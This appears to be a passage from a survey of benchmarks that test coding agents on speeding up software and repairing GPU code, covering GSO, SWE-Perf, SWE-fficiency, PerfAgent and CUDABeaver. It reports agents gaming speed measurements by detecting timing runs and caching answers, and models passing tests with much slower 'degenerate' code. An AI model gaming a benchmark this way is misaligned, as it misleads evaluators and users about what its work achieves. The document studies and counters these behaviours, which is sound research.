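In all three benchmarks, the code already passes its tests, and the agent has to make it faster without changing what it does. Some of the developers' changes probably fixed earlier slowdowns, but the benchmarks don't treat those cases separately. None of the three contains bugs that an agent must fix without slowing the code down. CUDABeaver does, for GPU code, and SWE-GPU-Bench includes speed tasks from real GPU software.

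### Why speed is harder to grade than correctness

A functional test normally gives the same result every time, but a program's run time varies from run to run, depending on what else the processor is doing and which data happen to be in its fastest memory. *Merged, Not Measured* cites research from 2009 in which the order in which a program's parts were joined and the size of its environment settings, both irrelevant details, could turn a measured speedup into a slowdown. It also cites a 2019 study of rented cloud computers in which a 10% slowdown could be detected only by running both versions on the same machine in random order.

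The size of a speedup also depends on the machine. A change that reduces memory traffic may help a lot on one processor and little on another. The benchmarks therefore time the agent's patch and the expert's patch on the same kind of machine, instead of requiring a fixed number of seconds.

The measurement also needs a suitable workload, which is the task being timed. For example, the version of `largest` that sorts the list would look slower than the original only on a long list. A workload has to run the changed code enough times for a difference to exceed the noise in the timings.

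Such workloads have been hard for models to write. In *SWE-fficiency*, Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the experts' patches and the files those patches changed, and asked it for workloads that would reveal the speedup. In 47% of cases, the expert's patch made no significant difference to the result on the model's workload. The researchers' own workloads showed a larger gain 76% of the time, though the researchers had also read the developers' discussions, which the model had not.

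### Three designs

| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 from 10 projects | 140 from 9 projects | 498 from 9 projects |
| Agent receives | code and one performance test | code and a list of functions to speed up | code and the workload |
| Workload | tests written by a model, some of them hidden | the project's own unit tests | a script written by the researchers |
| Correctness check | output must match a stored result | the same unit tests | existing tests that cover the expert's changes |
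| Score | share of tasks with at least 95% of the expert's speed | average gain that is statistically secure | harmonic mean of speedup ratios |

Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) built GSO by having a language model search projects' histories for changes that improved performance. A model then wrote performance tests for each change, and the researchers kept the changes that clearly sped up several tests and reviewed them by hand. Of the 102 tasks, 70 come from the numerical computing library NumPy and the data analysis library pandas. About 60% of the experts' solutions change code in languages other than Python, because Python libraries often implement their most demanding computations in faster languages such as C.

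One test printed in the GSO paper times text replacement in NumPy. It downloads a book, adds 1,000 random strings, and replaces words such as "the" and "and" throughout. It checks correctness by comparing only the number of entries and the first five entries with a stored result, so a patch that corrupted the sixth entry would pass. GSO runs other tests on the same function, but this example shows that a test with a realistic workload can still check correctness only weakly.

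For *SWE-Perf*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 102,241 pull requests from the 12 projects in SWE-bench and ran the projects' existing unit tests before and after each suitable change. They found 1,696 candidates in which tests became at least 30% faster. They then repeated each measurement 20 times, removed outliers and kept 140 tasks with a reliable gain of more than 5%.

SWE-Perf hides the tests from the agent, which might otherwise delete everything that the tests don't use. The agent is told which functions to speed up. In the oracle setting, these are the functions that the expert changed, and the model also receives the files that contain them. In the "realistic" setting, they are the functions that the tests call, and the agent has to find out what makes them slow.

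For SWE-fficiency, Ma and colleagues started with 96,457 pull requests from nine Python projects. They kept those that mentioned performance, changed actual code and left the project's tests unchanged, because a change that comes with new tests usually alters what the program does. SWE-bench requires changed tests, so the two benchmarks have no tasks in common.

Two of the researchers then spent about 200 hours writing workloads for 1,041 candidates, using the developers' timing scripts where possible. They kept the 498 tasks in which the expert's patch reduced the average run time by more than twice the standard deviation of the new run times. The agent has to find the relevant correctness tests itself. The median task has 7,723 of them, because even a small change to a shared function can affect thousands of tests.

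### Speedup ratios

A patch's speedup is the old run time divided by the new one. SWE-fficiency compares the agent's speedup with the expert's:

$$\text{SR} = \frac{T_{\text{before}}/T_{\text{agent}}}{T_{\text{before}}/T_{\text{expert}}} = \frac{T_{\text{expert}}}{T_{\text{agent}}}$$

SR stands for speedup ratio. At 1, the agent's version is exactly as fast as the expert's. At 0.5 it takes twice as long.

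In the task `pandas-dev__pandas-50524`, pandas compares columns of data slowly because it converts every value into a general-purpose Python object. The expert avoided that conversion for all columns and made the workload 20.5 times as fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a shortcut for columns with no missing values, which made the workload 2.3 times as fast. The model's speedup ratio is 2.3/20.5, or about 0.11.

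SWE-fficiency combines the ratios of all N tasks with a harmonic mean, which gives low values much more weight than an ordinary average does:

$$\text{score} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} 1/\max(\text{SR}_i,\ 0.001)}$$

The floor of 0.001 limits how much any one task can lower the score. If an agent matches the expert on nine tasks out of ten and reaches a ratio of 0.1 on the other, the arithmetic mean is (9 + 0.1)/10 = 0.91, and the harmonic mean is 10/(9 + 10), or about 0.53. The table also shows the result if the low ratio falls to the floor.

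| Rule | Nine tasks at 1.0, one at 0.1 | Nine tasks at 1.0, one at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Harmonic mean (SWE-fficiency) | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Share of tasks at 0.95 or above (GSO) | 90% | 90% |

A patch that fails the correctness tests counts as no change, so its ratio is 1 divided by the expert's speedup. If the expert doubled the speed, a failed patch gets 0.5. If the expert made the workload 1,000 times as fast, a failed patch gets 0.001 and adds as much to the sum as 1,000 tasks on which the agent matched the expert. The largest expert speedup in SWE-fficiency is about 249,000 times.

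GSO also uses a harmonic mean, but only within a task, to combine the speedups from several tests. Shetty and colleagues chose it because a huge gain on one test could otherwise hide a loss on another. If a patch makes one test ten times slower and another 1,000 times faster, the geometric mean of the speedups is 10, while the harmonic mean is 0.2. A task counts as solved if the agent's patch is correct and its harmonic mean speedup relative to the expert's version is at least 0.95. A patch that reaches 90% of the expert's speed gets no credit. GSO reports the results as OPT@K, its version of pass@k.

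SWE-Perf reports a cautious estimate of the percentage of run time saved. Its software reduces the original run times by 1%, then 2% and so on, and checks each time whether the new version is still significantly faster. The score for each test is the last percentage that passes this check. If a program's run time falls from 10 seconds to 8, the score is just under 20% when the measurements have little noise, but may be close to 0 when they have a lot.

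### The first scores

Models from 2025 did badly on all three benchmarks. On GSO, Claude 4 did best, solving fewer than 5% of the tasks in one attempt, while GPT-4o solved none. About 70% of Claude's patches were correct, so most of its failures were patches that worked but weren't fast enough. OpenAI's o4-mini, with ten attempts per task, solved 21.4% of the tasks that needed only Python and 4.0% of the others.

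Shetty and colleagues also gave o4-mini a written plan of the expert's solution, including which files to change and how, but it solved only 5.7% of the tasks in one attempt. On FeedbackEval's short programs, advice from someone who had seen the solution was often enough for a repair. GSO's experts changed a median of 108 lines, often in C, and carrying out a plan that large was evidently difficult in itself.

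On SWE-Perf, the experts' patches scored 10.85%. The best model score was 2.26%, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the agent harness OpenHands. Among models that received the right files and wrote a single patch, Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest, at 1.76%.

Fifteen models scored between 0.024 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 0.225 (Claude Opus 4.5) on SWE-fficiency. Many weaker models broke the program while trying to speed it up. GPT-5 Mini, for example, solved 62.6% of SWE-bench Verified, but 45% of its SWE-fficiency patches failed the correctness tests. Ma and colleagues profiled the successful patches of several older models and found that over 68% of the experts' speedup came from functions the models had not edited.

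### The audit of July 2026

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, tested whether the experts' own patches still produce a speedup on other machines. They ran all 740 patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, for 12 trials per patch. Two types had Intel processors and two had AMD, all from machine generations that Google introduced between 2019 and 2025. Each machine had 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory.

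| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Ran properly in all 12 trials | 98 | 138 | 498 |
| Expert's patch was faster in all 12 | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in run time | −54.2% | −0.03% | −56.0% |
| Median variation between trials (standard deviation, in percentage points) | 3.8 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

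Each benchmark's "own rule" is the one its builders used to select tasks. These rules differ in strictness, so 39, 11 and 411 are not directly comparable. GSO generally requires every selected test to run at least 1.2 times as fast with the expert's patch. If a single test drops to 1.15 on one machine, the task is disqualified, even though the patch still helps. SWE-fficiency only requires the gain to be larger than twice the standard deviation. For GSO, the 91 tasks with a consistent speedup therefore give a fairer idea of how many are usable than the 39 that pass its own rule.

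SWE-Perf has a more basic problem: its gains were so small that even a little noise could hide them, although its timings varied less than those of the other two benchmarks. The median of 0.03% somewhat understates the typical gain, because it comes from SWE-Perf's cautious scoring method, while the other two medians come from plain run times. Even so, for about two thirds of the tasks, the expert's patch was no faster than the original code in at least one trial.

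Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to ordinary unit tests, which developers write to be quick. The tests in SWE-Perf take 0.28 seconds on average. SWE-Perf's selection process probably made the problem worse. It involved timing a huge number of tests (a single version of the library xarray has over 220,000), and among that many, some will look faster by luck. The 20 repetitions removed most of the false gains, but they all used the same machine setup, and the statistical threshold was lenient.

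SWE-Perf scores are thus weak evidence of an agent's skill. A difference between 2.26% and 1.76% means little when most of the experts' gains can't be reproduced on another machine.

### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

By the end of April 2026, eight submissions had appeared on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards, all using OpenHands. The last two columns show their results on individual SWE-fficiency tasks.

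| Model | GSO | SWE-fficiency score | Median speedup ratio | Tasks on which it beat the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 0.155 | 1.006 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 0.148 | 1.004 | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% | 0.225 | 0.986 | 212 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% | 0.102 | 0.993 | 235 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.7% | 0.116 | 0.858 | 164 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 0.106 | 0.919 | 185 |
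| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 0.157 | 0.950 | 228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% | 0.031 | 0.497 | 38 |

Claude Opus 4.6 led GSO, and Claude Opus 4.5 led SWE-fficiency. The two leaderboards ranked 9 of the 28 possible pairs of models in opposite orders. GPT-5 was second on one and seventh on the other.

Ma and colleagues report that agents achieve less than 0.23 times the expert's speedup on average. This figure is a harmonic mean, and it understates how well a typical patch performs. On the median task, Opus 4.5 reached 98.6% of the expert's speed. Its low score comes from a few tasks on which the expert's gain was very large and the model's was not.

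In each of the eight submissions, the ten worst tasks out of 498 accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum that determines the score. For Opus 4.5, one task with a ratio of 0.00134 made up a third of the sum. Matching the expert on that task would have raised the model's score from 0.225 to about 0.34. LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* page lists a newer record of 0.348 for MiniMax M3, from June 2026, but an improvement of that size could come from better work on hundreds of tasks or from success on one.

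Chen and colleagues tried raising the floor from 0.001 to 0.5, so that the worst possible result counts against an agent by only one unit more than matching the expert. Six of the eight models changed rank, and Opus 4.6 moved to first place with a score of 0.952. They don't propose 0.5 as the correct value. That floor would treat a patch that breaks the program about as leniently as one that is half as fast as the expert's. A company that worries about rare, severe slowdowns might prefer the original rule, but the median is a better guide to how an agent does on an ordinary task.

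Differences in scoring explain only part of the disagreement between the leaderboards. When Chen and colleagues applied GSO's pass mark to the SWE-fficiency results, 6 pairs were still ranked in opposite orders. The remaining disagreement presumably comes from the tasks, since far more of GSO's tasks require C and other low-level languages.

### What ten submissions solve together

The audit also looked at the best patch for each task among ten public submissions. Together, GSO and SWE-fficiency had 450 tasks that stayed valid on all machines. At least one submission matched or beat the expert on 384 of them (85.3%), and at least one correct patch was faster than the original code on 449. On the 66 tasks where no submission matched the expert, the best patch typically reached 85% to 88% of the expert's speedup.

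No single agent matched this result, and picking the best of ten patches afterwards is generous. But it is less artificial here than in bug repair, because a developer with ten patches for a slow workload can time them. The hard part is still making sure that the fastest patch is correct.

The agents don't seem to have lacked the ideas needed for the 66 remaining tasks. In 32 of them, the best patch used the same type of optimisation as the expert's, such as a better algorithm or lower memory use, but applied it less thoroughly. A language model assigned these types, which are broad enough that two patches of the same type can still be quite different.

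### PerfAgent: measuring before and after each attempt

Agents often stop too early. Shetty and colleagues allowed some of theirs more than 200 steps, but 75% of the runs ended before 100. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness designed to counter this. The harness runs a profiler, which records where a program spends its time, and gives the agent a summary of the slowest parts. When the agent submits a patch, the harness rebuilds the project, runs the tests that the patch affects and profiles the program again. It then gives the agent the new results and has it continue, for up to five rounds, and keeps the fastest correct patch.

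One GSO task was to speed up text replacement in NumPy. About 80% of the time went into creating a separate object for every piece of text inside NumPy's C code. PerfAgent uses a profiler that can measure time spent within that code, unlike Python's built-in one. With GPT-5.1, the agent tried shortcuts in Python for two rounds, then wrote a dedicated C function in the third and improved it in the fourth. The fourth patch ran 5.87 times as fast as the original code. The fifth was very slightly slower, so the harness kept the fourth.

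GPT-5.1 matched the expert on 19.6% of GSO tasks with OpenHands and on 39.2% with PerfAgent. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, a selection of 100 tasks, the share rose from 26% to 74%. PerfAgent also did better than the best of five ordinary attempts, at lower cost, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain.

The GSO result is more convincing than the SWE-fficiency result. SWE-fficiency grades speed on the same workload it gives the agent, so a harness that keeps the fastest patch on that workload selects directly for the score. GSO's hidden tests make this harder, and the rate still doubled.

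### Gaming the clock

Agents can improve a speed measurement without making the software any better. While developing SWE-fficiency, Ma and colleagues saw patches that detected when the program was being timed and sped it up only then. Others saved the answer from one timing run and reused it in the next. The harness now rejects patches that add code that inspects what called it, and it runs every repetition in a fresh process so that saved answers don't carry over.

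Shetty and colleagues had a similar problem. Their draft tests called the same function repeatedly with the same input, and models stored the output. The researchers removed the repetition and dropped some tasks that trivial caching could solve. GSO's leaderboard now also has a "Hack-Adjusted" column, which lowers a model's score when an automatic detector finds a deceptive optimisation.

Other patches are legitimate but speed up the code only for some inputs. In a Matplotlib task, the expert made rotations 1.9 times as fast by simplifying the arithmetic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stored the most recent rotation and reused it if the next angle was the same. This made the workload run 2.4 times as fast, and the model beat the expert with a ratio of about 1.29. A user who rotates by a different angle each time would gain nothing from Claude's patch.

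Forbidding all such patches would be too strict, because developers also optimise for particular cases. NumPy's maintainers accepted a change that speeds up work on small arrays and slightly slows down work on large ones, because small arrays are so common. Timing a patch on several hidden workloads, as GSO does, is a better way to find out how widely it helps. SWE-fficiency has only one workload per task.

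### Speed fixes in public projects

Outside benchmarks, agents' speed fixes rarely come with a proper measurement. *Merged, Not Measured*, published in September 2026, examined 1,262 performance fixes that six coding agents had submitted to 582 public projects. Agents changed tests in 37% of the fixes, but only 11% included a performance test or benchmark. Maintainers merged 57% of the fixes they had decided on, and fixes with tests of any kind were no more likely to be merged. But the merge rate rose from about a third to 70% as the agent's record in the project improved.

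The agent Devin wrote one fix that did include a performance test, for the scheduling software Cal.com. Devin reported that a function for finding free appointments had taken about 6 seconds and now took 70 milliseconds. The test required the function to finish within 2 seconds, and a maintainer suggested lowering the limit to 1 second. Even with the lower limit, the function could become 14 times slower than Devin's figure before the test failed. The maintainers merged the fix 1.1 hours after Devin submitted it, and nobody in the discussion reported repeating the measurement.

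The researchers reran 30 merged fixes, all of which had changed a test. Of these, 18 delivered the promised improvement and 3 delivered part of it. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that no test covered.

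## CUDABeaver: repairing GPU code without slowing it down

In GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, an agent starts with a working program and has to make it faster. *CUDA Beaver* (Li, Fazzini and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a model can repair broken programs for graphics processors (GPUs) and keep them fast. People use GPUs for computing mainly because they are fast, so a correct but slow repair may be worth little.

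### How a GPU program works

A computer's main processor, the CPU, has a few powerful cores, while a GPU carries out thousands of simple calculations at once. CUDA is NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. A CUDA program runs partly on the CPU, which starts functions called kernels that each run on the GPU in many parallel threads.

This kernel, adapted from an example in NVIDIA's *Intro to CUDA C++*, adds two lists of numbers:

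```
__global__ void add(float* a, float* b, float* c, int n) {
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < n)
        c[i] = a[i] + b[i];
}
```

Every thread runs the same code. Threads come in blocks of up to 1,024, and the second line gives each thread its own number, `i`, based on its block and its place in the block. Thread 0 adds the first pair of numbers, thread 1 the next pair, and so on. For lists of 1,000 numbers, the CPU could start four blocks of 256 threads. Of these 1,024 threads, 24 have nothing to add, and the line `if (i < n)` keeps them from writing beyond the end of the list.

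The CPU and the GPU usually have separate memories, so the program has to copy the lists to the GPU and the result back, or leave the copying to NVIDIA's driver. Needless copying can make a program slow even when its kernels are fast.

GPU errors are hard to trace because the CPU starts a kernel and moves on to the next instruction without waiting for the kernel to finish. If a thread accesses memory outside its arrays, the error appears only at a later call that checks for errors. *Kernel Rules and Error Handling*, from code.europa.eu, warns that this call is often a memory copy far away in the code. According to NVIDIA, every later call then returns the same error until the program clears it. An error log can therefore point to a line that has no bug.

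### Two ways to fix a data race

Threads that share data can also interfere with each other. The following kernel should add up a list of numbers, starting from a total of 0:

```
__global__ void sum(int* numbers, int* total, int n) {
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < n)
        *total = *total + numbers[i];
}
```

Each thread reads the total, adds its own number and writes the result back. If the list is 0, 1, 2, 3 and four threads read the total at the same moment, all four read 0. They then write 0, 1, 2 and 3, each overwriting the one before, so the final total is whichever number was written last. Programmers call this a data race. Modular's GPU programming exercise *Debugging Race Conditions* has a similar program, in which the total should be 6 but comes out as 0.

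One repair uses an "atomic" addition, which no other thread can interrupt. Emory University's *Special problems that can occur when using parallel execution* uses it to correct a program in which four threads each add 1 and the result is 1:

```
-        *total = *total + numbers[i];
+        atomicAdd(total, numbers[i]);
```

Another repair gives all the work to thread 0:

```
-    if (i < n)
-        *total = *total + numbers[i];
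+    if (i == 0)
+        for (int j = 0; j < n; j++)
+            *total = *total + numbers[j];
```

Both versions return 6, and both pass any test that checks only the total. But with a million numbers, thread 0 in the second version does a million additions while every other thread does nothing. Modular uses this kind of repair as its model answer for teaching, and notes that it amounts to serial computation on a parallel device. The atomic version isn't ideal either, because the threads have to take turns updating the total. A fast program would have each block compute a subtotal first.

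In the second kind of repair, which Li and colleagues call "repair by degeneration", the model passes the tests by replacing optimised code with simpler, slower code.

### 213 programs that models got wrong

CUDABeaver, published in May 2026, has 213 tasks. To make them, Li and colleagues had six models write CUDA programs and kept failed attempts. In 17 cases the model's program had passed its checks, and the researchers added a fault by hand. The programs are 20 to 450 lines long.

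The largest group, 84 tasks, comes from Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, which asks models to write GPU kernels for 250 neural network operations. Other tasks involve sample programs, NVIDIA's mathematical libraries, or highly tuned code such as FlashAttention, a fast method for computing attention in language models.

For each task, the model receives a description of what the program should do, the faulty program, the error log, and the commands that build and test the program. The model can change only one file and has up to five attempts, with a message about the failure after each. Some tasks forbid certain library functions, so that a model can't replace the faulty kernel with a call to NVIDIA's matrix code.

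Li and colleagues used a failed program as a task only if it failed the same way every time, its repair involved more than a typo, and at least one model had repaired it correctly. They also chose the tasks to cover different kinds of failure. The table shows how the programs initially fail and how many GPT-5.4 repaired when speed didn't count. The repair rates cover 200 of the tasks.

| Starting failure | Tasks | Repaired by GPT-5.4 |
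|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 105 | 47.5% |
| Gives wrong results | 45 | 60.0% |
| "Perf-broken" | 41 | 70.7% |
| Crashes over memory | 18 | 56.2% |
| Exceeds the time limit | 4 | 1 of 2 |

During the test, software sorts each attempt into one of eight finer categories, one for success and seven for kinds of failure, including a mismatch with the test program and a lack of GPU memory.

GPT-5.4 had more trouble with programs that don't compile than with those that give wrong results. In DebugBench, by contrast, GPT-4 did best on syntax errors. The difference probably lies in where the errors come from. DebugBench's syntax errors are mostly small slips that GPT-4 put into working code on request. The errors in CUDABeaver come from a model's own unsuccessful attempt to write difficult code, and some tasks need instructions that exist only on NVIDIA's newest chips.

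The name "perf-broken" suggests that these 41 programs give correct results but run too slowly. If so, a model could have passed by returning them unchanged whenever speed didn't count. Yet six of the seven models passed on fewer than half of the programs. Either the programs have other faults too or the models broke working code, and Li and colleagues don't define the group precisely enough to tell which.

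### The performance gate

A repair in CUDABeaver passes if it is correct and also fast enough compared with a reference program for the same task:

$$\text{pass} = \text{correct} \;\text{ and }\; \frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{repaired}}} \geq p$$

T is the run time, and p sets how strict the gate is. If the reference takes 2 milliseconds and p is 0.7, the default, the repaired program may take up to about 2.9 milliseconds. At p = 1 it must run at least as fast as the reference, and at p = 1.5 it may take at most 1.3 milliseconds. At p = 0 speed doesn't matter, as in DebugBench or SWE-bench.

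Li and colleagues timed each program another ten times to reduce noise. The ten results usually varied by less than 1%, but for about a quarter of the programs they varied by more than 3%. About a fifth of the passing programs couldn't run this way, so they have only one measurement.

The table shows the share of tasks each model solved within five attempts.

| Model | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.7 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
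|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.5% | 37.5% | 30.0% | 24.5% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 33.0% | 31.0% | 22.0% | 15.0% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5% | 26.0% | 20.0% | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.5% | 23.5% | 20.5% | 16.5% | 9.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 22.0% | 21.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% | 7.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.5% | 15.5% | 13.5% | 12.0% | 6.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 13.5% | 13.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 5.0% |

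GPT-5.4's score fell 40 points between the loosest and the strictest gate, more than any other model's. Its lead over the weakest model shrank from 42 points to 10.5. These models would look much further apart on a benchmark that checks only correctness than on one that also requires speed.

The 40-point loss overstates the problem, though, because a gate of 1.5 requires a program one and a half times as fast as the reference, which goes beyond repair into optimisation. GPT-5.4 lost 25.5 points between p = 0 and the default of 0.7.

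Most of that loss comes at the first step, when p rises from 0 to 0.1 and GPT-5.4 loses 18 points, or 36 of the 200 tasks the scores appear to cover. These programs passed the tests but apparently ran at less than a tenth of the reference speed. Only one more fell between 0.1 and 0.3. The other models lost at most two points at the first step. GPT-5.4 may have fallen back on very slow code unusually often, or some of its programs may have had no valid timing and counted as infinitely slow. Li and colleagues don't break these cases down.

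### Slow from the start, or slowed by the repair?

A program can fail the gate for reasons other than degeneration. The faulty program may have had a slow design, so that even a perfect one-line fix would leave it slower than the reference. The reference may also be very hard to match, for example if NVIDIA's engineers tuned it. Li and colleagues recognise both possibilities.

To separate them from degeneration, CUDABeaver takes the tasks that each model solved at p = 0 and compares the speed of programs that passed on the first attempt with that of programs that passed later. If models give up on optimised code when they get into difficulty, the later programs should be slower. The paper also reports a "degeneration rate", the share of later passes that were slower than the reference. It ranged from 9.1% to 56.2% across models and was about a third overall.

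Comparing a model with itself does not rule out differences in the references, although Li and colleagues argue that it does. A run ends as soon as a program passes, so first-attempt passes and later passes are for different tasks. The tasks that needed several attempts are presumably harder, and their references may be harder to match as well.

The degeneration rate also needs a comparison with first attempts, which the results for different gates roughly allow. At p = 0, the seven models produced 381 passing programs in total. At p = 1, only 210 still passed, so 45% of the 381 were slower than the reference. If only about a third of the later passes were that slow, first-attempt passes must have been slow more often than later ones. One would expect the opposite if models resort to slower code after repeated failures. This is only an indication, because the 45% and the one-third figure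 may not cover exactly the same runs.

Many repairs pass the tests but run slowly, though it is much less clear that the repairing made them slow. A better test would compare each repair with the smallest change that makes the same program work. The Precise Debugging Benchmark can do this because its builders implanted the bugs and know the original code. Most CUDABeaver tasks have no working original, because the model that wrote the program never produced a working version.

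The models also had little chance to correct a slow repair. None of the feedback messages that Li and colleagues list mentions speed. GPT-5.4's runs apparently ended at the first correct program, and the gate was applied afterwards, since the number of failed tasks reported for the model matches its score at p = 0. An agent given timings for its programs, as PerfAgent's is, might do considerably better.

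### First attempts and later repairs

Two models can reach the same pass@5 in different ways, so Li and colleagues split the score in two:

$$\text{pass@}5 = \text{pass@}1 + (1 - \text{pass@}1)\cdot r$$

Here r is the repair rate, the share of tasks that the model failed on its first attempt but solved on a later one. With the default settings, GPT-5.4 solved 14.5% of the tasks at once. It then solved 17.1% of the remaining 85.5%, which adds 14.6 points and gives a pass@5 of 29.1%. (The gate experiment has 30.0% for the same setting because it covers fewer tasks.)

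| Model | First attempt | Repair rate | Within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.5% | 17.1% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 15.5% | 8.9% | 23.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.7% | 8.1% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 10.3% | 9.9% | 19.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 13.6% | 6.0% | 18.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 7.5% | 5.6% | 12.7% |

Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemma 4 did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on the first attempt, but GPT-5.4 finished ahead because it made much better use of later attempts.

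In CUDABeaver, a model's first attempt is already a repair, because the model starts from somebody else's faulty program. A high first-attempt score therefore indicates that a model finds the fault straight away, while a high repair rate indicates that it learns from a failed fix. Li and colleagues instead describe the first kind of model as strong at generating code and the second as strong at debugging.

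Most failed runs got stuck. The software stops a run early if the model resubmits its last program, returns to an earlier one, keeps alternating between kinds of failure, or gets the same error three times in a row. One of these happened in 85.4% of failed tasks for GPT-5.4 and over 98% for the other five models. GPT-5.4 mostly repeated the same error, while Qwen3.6-27B and GLM-4.7 resubmitted an unchanged program in about half of their failed tasks. Li and colleagues treat unchanged programs and repeated errors as further signs of degeneration, though neither involves speed.

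### Settings that reorder the models

Li and colleagues also varied three other settings, one at a time, and checked whether the models kept their order. They measured this with Kendall's τ (tau), a rank correlation. It considers every pair of models and counts how many pairs have the same order in both rankings (C) and how many have switched (D):

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Two identical rankings give 1, and two opposite rankings give −1.

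The biggest reordering came from how the model used its five attempts. In the iterative setting, it sees its earlier programs and what went wrong with them, while in the repeated setting it starts from the original faulty program each time.

| Model | Iterative | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 23.0% | 13.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.2% | 13.6% |
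| Kimi K2.6 | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.7% | 12.2% |

Six models make 15 pairs, and four of those pairs switched order. Qwen3.6-Plus dropped behind Gemma 4, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-27B, and Kimi K2.6 overtook Qwen3.6-27B. Kendall's τ is therefore (11 − 4)/15, or 0.47. With MiniMax M2.7 included, it is 0.62.

No score moved by more than 9.9 points, far less than the 40 points GPT-5.4 lost to the performance gate. But the models in the middle were so close together that small changes reordered them. In the iterative setting, Qwen3.6-27B and Kimi K2.6 were one task apart. The gate lowered all the scores together, so GPT-5.4 stayed first at every level, but some lower ranks changed. At p = 1, for instance, Gemma 4 fell from third to fifth.

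Chance could also explain some of the reordering. A score of 20% on 213 tasks has a margin of error of about five points, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether the switches were larger than chance would produce. The two settings also differed in ways besides memory. The repeated attempts used a higher "temperature", which makes a model's answers more varied, and an iterative run could end early when the model got stuck.

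The amount of feedback affected GPT-5.4 the most. The table shows the scores with no feedback, with three increasingly detailed levels of feedback, and with the raw log of the failed run. "No feedback" presumably means the model gets no report on its own attempts, since each task comes with the original error log.

| Feedback | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.6-Plus | Kimi K2.6 | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
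| None | 31.0% | 16.9% | 14.6% | 18.3% | 9.9% |
| Level 1 | 30.5% | 18.3% | 14.1% | 16.4% | 9.9% |
| Level 2 | 41.3% | 24.4% | 23.9% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| Level 3 (default) | 29.1% | 23.0% | 18.8% | 21.6% | 19.2% |
| Raw log | 43.7% | 25.8% | 20.7% | 22.1% | 15.0% |

GPT-5.4 scored 31.0% without feedback and 43.7% with the raw log. With the default messages, which rearrange the log by type of failure, it scored 29.1%, slightly worse than with no feedback. Its headline score therefore comes from the feedback setting in which it did worst. For compile errors, the default messages quote only the first lines of the compiler's output, so they may have left out something GPT-5.4 could use. Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model, did best with the default messages. Kimi K2.6 did best at level 2 and got worse with more detail. FeedbackEval likewise found that more feedback on ordinary code isn't always better.

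Li and colleagues also planned a level with profiler data, but they report no results for it. Those results would be useful because a profiler is the tool most likely to show a model that its repair is slow.

The last setting was how many of its earlier attempts the model was shown. Five of the six models did best with fewer than the maximum of four. Gemma 4, for example, scored 27.7% with only its latest attempt and 21.6% with all four. A long record of failures may distract a model or keep it on an approach that doesn't work, but most of the differences were small enough to be noise.

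Li and colleagues compared the default ranking with one that uses each model's best setting. The τ between the two rankings was 0.73 for feedback settings and 0.60 for history settings. These figures may exaggerate how much the settings matter, because choosing the best of four or five results favours models that got a lucky one.

### What the tasks leave out

Each task limits the model to one file and includes the error log. The model doesn't have to find the right file in a large project or understand a user's complaint. *SWE-GPU-Bench* (2026), which uses changes to real GPU projects, requires both.

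The bugs are also unlike those in finished software. Half of the programs don't compile, and code that doesn't compile never reaches users. The bugs that do reach users are more like those in *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz*, whose testing tool found 43 previously unknown bugs in 14 CUDA programs, 19 of them in commercial libraries. They included illegal memory accesses, data races, and reads of uninitialized memory.

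CUDABeaver probably excludes many of the hardest GPU bugs because it accepts only failures that occur every time. A data race depends on the timing of the threads, so the same program can fail on one run and work on the next. Accepting only consistent failures makes the grading fair, but it removes the cases in which a programmer can't be sure whether a fix has worked.

Another rule required that some model had already repaired each program correctly, which should have guaranteed that every task was solvable. Yet in the main test, all seven models failed on 91 of the 208 tasks that Li and colleagues sorted by difficulty, even when speed didn't count. Perhaps the earlier repairs came from other models or from lucky attempts. Li and colleagues say they kept the share of very hard tasks high to leave room for better models. But unsolved tasks can also be faulty, as OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench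 Verified and Pro showed, and nobody appears to have audited CUDABeaver. GPT-5.4 solved 111 of the 117 tasks that any model solved, so it may have been closer to the highest achievable score than 55.5% suggests.

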